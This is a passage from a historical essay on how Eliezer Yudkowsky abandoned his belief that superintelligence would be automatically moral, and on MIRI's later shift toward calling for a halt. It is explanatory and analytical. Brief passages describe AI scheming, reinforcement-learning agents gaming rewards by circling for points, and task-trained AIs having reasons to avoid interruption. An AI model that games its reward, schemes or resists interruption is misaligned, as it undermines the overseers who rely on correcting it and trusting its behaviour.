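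Much of this is familiar from the 1990s, including the idea that humans shouldn't have the last word on morality. The essay's two-part plan also resembles the "split-case" view that Yudkowsky adopted in 2000. Under the plan, the AIs should find and follow moral truths if there are any. Otherwise, they should act on a compromise between the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. In an invented example, 50% of people end up with one theory, 30% with another and 20% with a third, and the AIs decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would.

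Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise would be worth less than a tenth as much as the best possible world, and that a world nobody steered by any moral view would be worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise. If so, leaving things to chance would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value. These figures are very speculative, and they can make almost any sacrifice by people alive today look small. Bentham's Bulldog suggests leaving nearby resources to humans, much as Bostrom suggested leaving them the Milky Way.

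In the 1990s, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to acquire good motives by thinking, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants people to build the motives in and check them before any handoff. Bentham's Bulldog's conditions include strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, stable preferences, a genuine interest in moral truth and a record of good decisions in less important matters.

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, also welcomes AI successors. People can welcome them because they think succession is inevitable or because they value intelligence for its own sake, for example, and neither reason depends on the claim that smarter minds are kinder. Müller and Cannon don't advocate human extinction, but they thought there were some arguments that it would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might be persuaded by them. Yudkowsky had once been ready to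 accept that conclusion if a superintelligence reached it.

### What language models can show

Both sides can now cite evidence from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe a common, mostly unspoken assumption that AI will become safer and more moral as it performs better.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites findings that language models consistently show high moral understanding, and argues that this makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded request. This counts against some older stories, such as Yudkowsky's 2003 example of the tiny mannequins. If you ask a modern chatbot to make people happy, it lists sensible suggestions. The paper still accepts that an AI's goals may go somewhat wrong in unfamiliar situations, and that people may find it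 hard to detect bad goals.

Heylighen thinks the models behave well because they learn from text that people wrote, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He also argues that they have no goals of their own, since they take their aims from users and, unlike living things, don't need to keep themselves alive. This argument fits a question-answering chatbot better than an AI trained to complete long tasks, which can have reasons to avoid interruption without any survival instinct. Even Heylighen thinks people still have work to do to ensure that the models apply the ethical values they have learned.

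His explanation also shows why these models are weak evidence about minds in general. A child who grows up in Denmark learns Danish, and a cleverer child may learn it faster, but this doesn't show that intelligence leads to Danish. Similarly, a language model trained on human writing learns what people approve of, and a more capable one learns it better. The old argument was about a mind that starts without human values and reaches the right ones by thinking, so a model that learned from billions of human sentences can't test it.

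Bostrom allowed for something like this in 2012. He wrote that an AI copied directly from a human brain might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them as it became superintelligent, though copying or later changes could corrupt them. A language model is a much looser copy of many people at once, including cruel ones.

Comparing weaker models with stronger ones doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on an ability test where the old one scored 60, and 90 on an ethics test where the old one scored 70. The improvement in ethics might come from greater intelligence, but it might also come from more human text or extra training in good behavior, which companies often change at the same time. To tell these apart, researchers would need equally capable models that differ in how people trained them to behave. They would also have to watch what the models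 do when behaving well means giving something up, because an ethics test mostly measures what a model knows.

Dung thinks we can learn more from another kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to increase a numerical reward. Programmers can choose almost any reward, and the program will become skilled at earning it. Some programs that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended. They become better at getting the reward without becoming better at judging whether it's worth getting. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, after the models have learned from text.

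Dung notes that this evidence is limited too, because a game is a narrow task, and perhaps only some rewards can produce an AI that handles the whole range of real-world problems. If so, general intelligence would restrict an AI's goals after all, though not necessarily to good ones. It is also unclear what final goal a system has if it learned without rewards, and some philosophers think systems that learn only from examples can't have goals.

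The nature of minds in general may not matter much in practice if every superintelligence that people build is first trained on human text. Such a system could begin with far more knowledge of human values than Yudkowsky's 1998 design would have had, and perhaps with some attachment to them. Whether that attachment lasts depends partly on what developers reward in later training.

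## Since 2004: How the change of mind has been remembered and judged

Most people who know how Yudkowsky stopped believing in automatically moral machines know it from his 2008 memoir, in which he warned readers not to trust its dates. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that he could hardly bear to read his old work, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he wasn't sure of the order of events, let alone the years. He added in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* that he remembered why things had happened to him better than when. He gave E. T. Jaynes's probability textbook much of the credit for his new standards, but he didn't know whether he had read it before or after the day he saw his mistake.

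He also pointed out that people rebuild a memory each time they recall it. This affects memories of reasons as well as dates, and reasons are harder to check because archives contain less evidence of them.

### Dating the break

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky put the final break in late 2002, but the LessWrong Wiki puts it in 2003. He wrote in the memoir that he had gone six years without seeing the problem, which gives late 2002 if you count from his first essay and 2003 if you count from the 1997 ideas he was criticizing. The notices on his website don't settle the date either. In one he calls everything up to 2002 obsolete, and in another he disowns everything up to 2001 and calls 2002–2003 "an iffy call".

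The mailing lists narrow the date down a little. In April 2002 he was still contrasting evolution with intelligence, and in May 2003 he told Bill Hibbard that a well-meant AI would kill everyone. The break probably came between those dates, and late 2002 fits as well as any other time in that period.

A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier, and remembered "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in late 2000 or early 2001. It came out in June 2001, so this memory is imperfect too. The commenter may also have meant a different change. Someone worried about Yudkowsky's plans had good reason to feel relieved when he began designing an AI to be Friendly, but he still regarded Friendliness as a fallback then.

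Emil Gilliam has given his own account of one small part of the story. Yudkowsky recalled that Gilliam, annoyed by his habit of reading only what was online, bought him a book on errors of human judgment. In a comment on *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Gilliam corrected one detail, saying he had never read the book himself, and added that the online-only rule had been a joke. He dated his annoyance to 2002–2003, so Yudkowsky was starting to study those errors at about the time he says he discovered his own.

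### What the memoir leaves out

The archive supports the main outline: a design without human values in 1998, default goals in September 2000, a design for Friendliness in 2001, and by 2004 a belief that most ways of building a superintelligence would kill everyone. The memoir is less reliable about what Yudkowsky believed in between. He divides himself into Eliezer1997, Eliezer2000 and so on, each with a settled opinion, but his actual views were less consistent. By September 1998 he had already stopped promising that a superintelligence would spare anybody.

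The old posts are also harsher than the memoir might suggest. In the memoir, Yudkowsky presents his early view mainly as a mistake in reasoning, but it was a moral conviction too. When Bostrom wanted to ensure that superintelligences would be kind to people, Yudkowsky answered in December 1998 that doing so "would be immoral".

Bostrom does not appear in the posts about the turning points. There, Yudkowsky changes his mind because of a thought about Brian Atkins, a question from Gilliam and a science-fiction story he was writing. These may well have finally moved him, since he had resisted Bostrom's arguments for months. But a reader would not learn from the posts that someone had given him the main objection years before he accepted it.

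The memoir also lists the end of the open-source project among the few things he changed after he started thinking about Friendly AI. But he had marked that plan obsolete on 1 September 2000, two weeks before his first surviving post about default goals, because he thought a small team could do the work. The decision had more to do with budget than with his view of the danger.

Yudkowsky wrote these posts to teach people how to think, which affects how he interpreted his mistakes. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he says he once refused to define intelligence and didn't believe that any simple mathematics could capture it. This made his reasoning sloppy, but it also made him read widely about the brain and evolution instead of rushing to build his first clever idea. A commenter replied that people often say their mistakes turned out for the best, and asked whether the Yudkowsky of 1999 would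 have been just as pleased with how things had gone. Judging by the confidence of his 1999 plan, he would have been. Yudkowsky noted that if he had reached a real dead end, his readers probably wouldn't be hearing from him.

Shorter accounts leave out the intermediate steps. When LessWrong reran the memoir in 2012, the summary for *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening* presented Yudkowsky as realizing his mistakes all at once, when he imagined an optimization process. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that it was founded to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and that it turned to making AI safe around 2003.

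This is broadly right, but it skips the most interesting years, the two or three between when Yudkowsky noticed the problem and when he concluded that it should stop him.

### From building to calling for a halt

When Yudkowsky called "a full stop", he stopped working on his old designs but didn't give up on building an AI. He threw out the old theories and began studying probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to a mind that rewrites itself. He thought that if he ever understood his subject as well as Jaynes understood probability, he might be able to build a Friendly AI "and survive the experience".

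The Institute kept the same ambition for at least another ten years. By 2007 it described its purpose as developing safe, stable and self-modifying artificial general intelligence. In a video from about 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that the Institute would do it.

Outsiders had come to know the Singularity Institute for its warnings. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, criticized what he took to be its central belief, that anyone who builds an advanced AI without first proving the design safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that there were risks, but he had found no clear argument for this much stronger claim and had to construct one himself to criticize it. Someone who held this belief could still want to build the AI, but would think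 that hardly anyone else should.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript of a 2013 meeting, is the best record of this period. Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities, brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky told them that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem of Friendly AI, "so our mission: just go do it". He said he had never had much hope of giving another project that was about to destroy the world a set of results to make its AI safe. The work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement", he said, but it needed a project far more worried about safety than any that then existed.

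Much of the meeting was about whether an AI has to be safe from the ground up. Steinhardt suggested that the more safety research people do in advance, the later they can add the results to a project. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build by statistical learning, without anyone understanding exactly how it worked. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a part into a Friendly AI, provided it only learned about the world and made no decisions, especially about rewriting the AI. He was much more pessimistic about trying to add Friendliness to a finished AI.

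Steinhardt then asked why testing couldn't provide a guarantee. Yudkowsky's answer can be explained with a barrel of parts. If you draw 1,000 parts at random and they all work, you can reasonably expect the next one to have less than about a one in a thousand chance of failing, but only if it comes from the same barrel. An AI that has behaved well 10,000 times in simulation faces different conditions when it acts in the real world, and becoming superintelligent changes many more conditions that nobody could test beforehand. He would gladly have accepted a 99.999% guarantee, but he didn't believe that testing could provide even 90%.

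The same year, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, agreed on a compromise for its bylaws. The Institute would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself. Muehlhauser hoped that building one would never be necessary. He told Karnofsky's group that for most of its history the Institute had focused on strategy, community-building and training in rationality, which other organizations were now taking over.

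After that the Institute's plans became smaller and its outlook darker:

- **2017.** It no longer aimed first for an AI to look after the whole future. It wanted some careful team to build a minimal one, just capable enough to end the period of danger.
- **2020.** Nate Soares reported that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the research they had started in 2017, and that they were looking for another plan.
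- **2023.** It made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and put research behind policy and public communication.

About twenty years passed between Yudkowsky's conclusion that he didn't know how to build a safe superintelligence and the Institute's decision to campaign against anyone building one. The 2013 meeting helps explain that decision. The leading AI companies took the approach Yudkowsky was gloomiest about, training large systems first and trying to make them safe afterwards, while the Institute's own approach had stalled. The 2025 book and the draft treaty in its online resources continue the 2023 policy.

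People soon forgot how long the Institute's ambition to build Friendly AI had lasted. In 2025, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* revived an argument its writer had been having with the Institute since 2004, and participants in the discussion had to dig up old quotations to show that the plan had been serious.

### One ideology behind both?

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence and the fear that it will kill everyone come from one family of ideologies, which they trace back to twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, people who want to speed up AI development and people who warn of doom share a vision of the future in which a superintelligence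 either brings utopia or destroys humanity.

Yudkowsky is nearly the best example they could find. He began among the Extropians, called himself a Singularitarian, and still wanted a superintelligence after he came to fear one. Even the halt that MIRI has called for since 2023 is meant to last only until people know much more.

But a common origin doesn't show whether a fear is justified. In 1960, long before there were any Extropians, Norbert Wiener gave much the same warning about machines that people can't interrupt. Yudkowsky's history also shows how much a single premise can matter within a shared vision. Most of the beliefs that had persuaded him to hurry eventually persuaded him to stop, once he no longer thought that intelligence leads to morality. Attributing both positions to one ideology doesn't explain why he moved from one to the other.

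Gebru and Torres disagree with MIRI about the reasons, but they also want companies to stop trying to build artificial general intelligence. They want researchers to build systems that have defined tasks and that people can properly test.

### What an old mistake says about a new belief

By 2022 Yudkowsky was telling people that humanity was almost certain to die, and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, thought many of them believed it because Yudkowsky was the one saying it. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster was at best mixed, and that he tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Two of Garfinkel's examples come from the years when Yudkowsky was racing toward superintelligence. Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default, and he thought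 his own team might well build an artificial general intelligence before then.

These examples are fair but need some correction. In the plan he published in January 2000, Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology only a 50% chance of arriving by about 2010 and allowed for dates as late as 2020. Garfinkel also wrote that the Institute's founders saw an *aligned* superintelligence, built quickly enough, as the only way to manage the danger. But in 1999 Yudkowsky was not asking for an aligned one. He thought people were in no position to be picky about which kind they got, so the early record is worse than Garfinkel described.

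Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had been barely twenty, and that his website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". One compared the criticism to digging up somebody's high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, start an organization to prevent it and spend years working on it. The old prediction is also more relevant than an ordinary youthful error because it closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes now.

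The defence that Yudkowsky had publicly corrected himself is stronger, but it covers only some of the mistakes. In the memoir he argues against his earlier belief in automatic morality and admits that his arguments for going ahead at full speed would have got everyone killed. He does not criticise his nanotechnology forecasts in the same way. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he even lists his acceptance that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity among the things he had got right. Garfinkel was therefore justified in replying that the writing that defenders cited didn't really acknowledge the kinds of mistake on his list. He had chosen old examples partly because nobody can yet say how the newer predictions will turn out.

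Garfinkel later conceded that he had called his examples cherry-picked without explaining how he chose them, and that he had given too little support for his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. He still saw in Yudkowsky a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also warned that the first person to take an idea seriously may be too attached to it, and may have been early only because he became certain too quickly.

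Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but argued that anyone who breaks new ground will be wrong about some large things, and that most people with better records have them because they never made a large claim. He would listen to Yudkowsky about which ideas matter but discount Yudkowsky's probabilities.

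Ngo gave an example of how this would work. Suppose the value of an organization depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are true. Yudkowsky puts the chance at 90% and Ngo at 10%. Ngo halves the 90% to allow for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight and keeps 70% for his own view:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

The organization now looks about twice as valuable as it would if he ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two was small compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI research.

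Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought the probabilities could matter far more than this. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. At 50% it does so in one case in two, so the work is worth 5,000 times as much. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's considered figure was nearer 95%, which would reduce the difference to a factor of ten. Ngo objected that you shouldn't borrow one number from somebody without the rest of his opinions, such as how little he thinks money can do about AI. That is sensible advice for dividing up a budget, but it helps less with deciding how worried to be.

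Under Ngo's formula, treating the old mistakes as evidence that Yudkowsky is overconfident moves the estimate back toward what it would have been without him. If a reader of Garfinkel halves Yudkowsky's weight from 30% to 15%, the estimate falls from 20.5% to about 15%, which is still above the 10% that Ngo started with. It would fall below 10% only if Yudkowsky were so unreliable that his believing something was a reason to doubt it.

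The errors do not all lean toward doom, either. In 1999 Yudkowsky was too alarmed about nanotechnology but much less alarmed about AI than his arguments justified. Events have refuted the early dates, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so people have had to rely on argument to show that his old trust in one was a mistake. Anyone who counts that trust as a failed prediction is already assuming that he is right to be afraid now.

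Yudkowsky had spent six years on his old belief and risked his standing among AI researchers by giving it up, which counts modestly in favor of the new one. By 2022 his incentives had changed, because he was famous for predicting doom and would have lost a great deal by withdrawing the prediction. His reversal in 2002 is therefore not much evidence that he would change his mind again if he should.

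A reader of the memoir suggested that writing about "Eliezer1997" as if he were a stranger might make Yudkowsky overconfident in his current views. Yudkowsky answered that he had been overconfident without feeling it. He had thought of himself as modest while quietly calling things proven beyond a reasonable doubt. He concluded that humility is worth little unless you have real doubts and make plans in case they are right.

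Yudkowsky's reversal tested some of his beliefs much more than others. He re-examined his belief that intelligence and morality were linked, and gave it up. He kept his beliefs that an AI would improve itself rapidly past human level and that it would soon afterward have nanotechnology. He had held the belief about nanotechnology since his teens, and the crisis of 2002 gave him no reason to question it. His correction about morality is little evidence that the two beliefs he kept are right, and the forecasts that failed were about the same technologies. These two beliefs are therefore the strongest grounds for discounting his present confidence because of his past.
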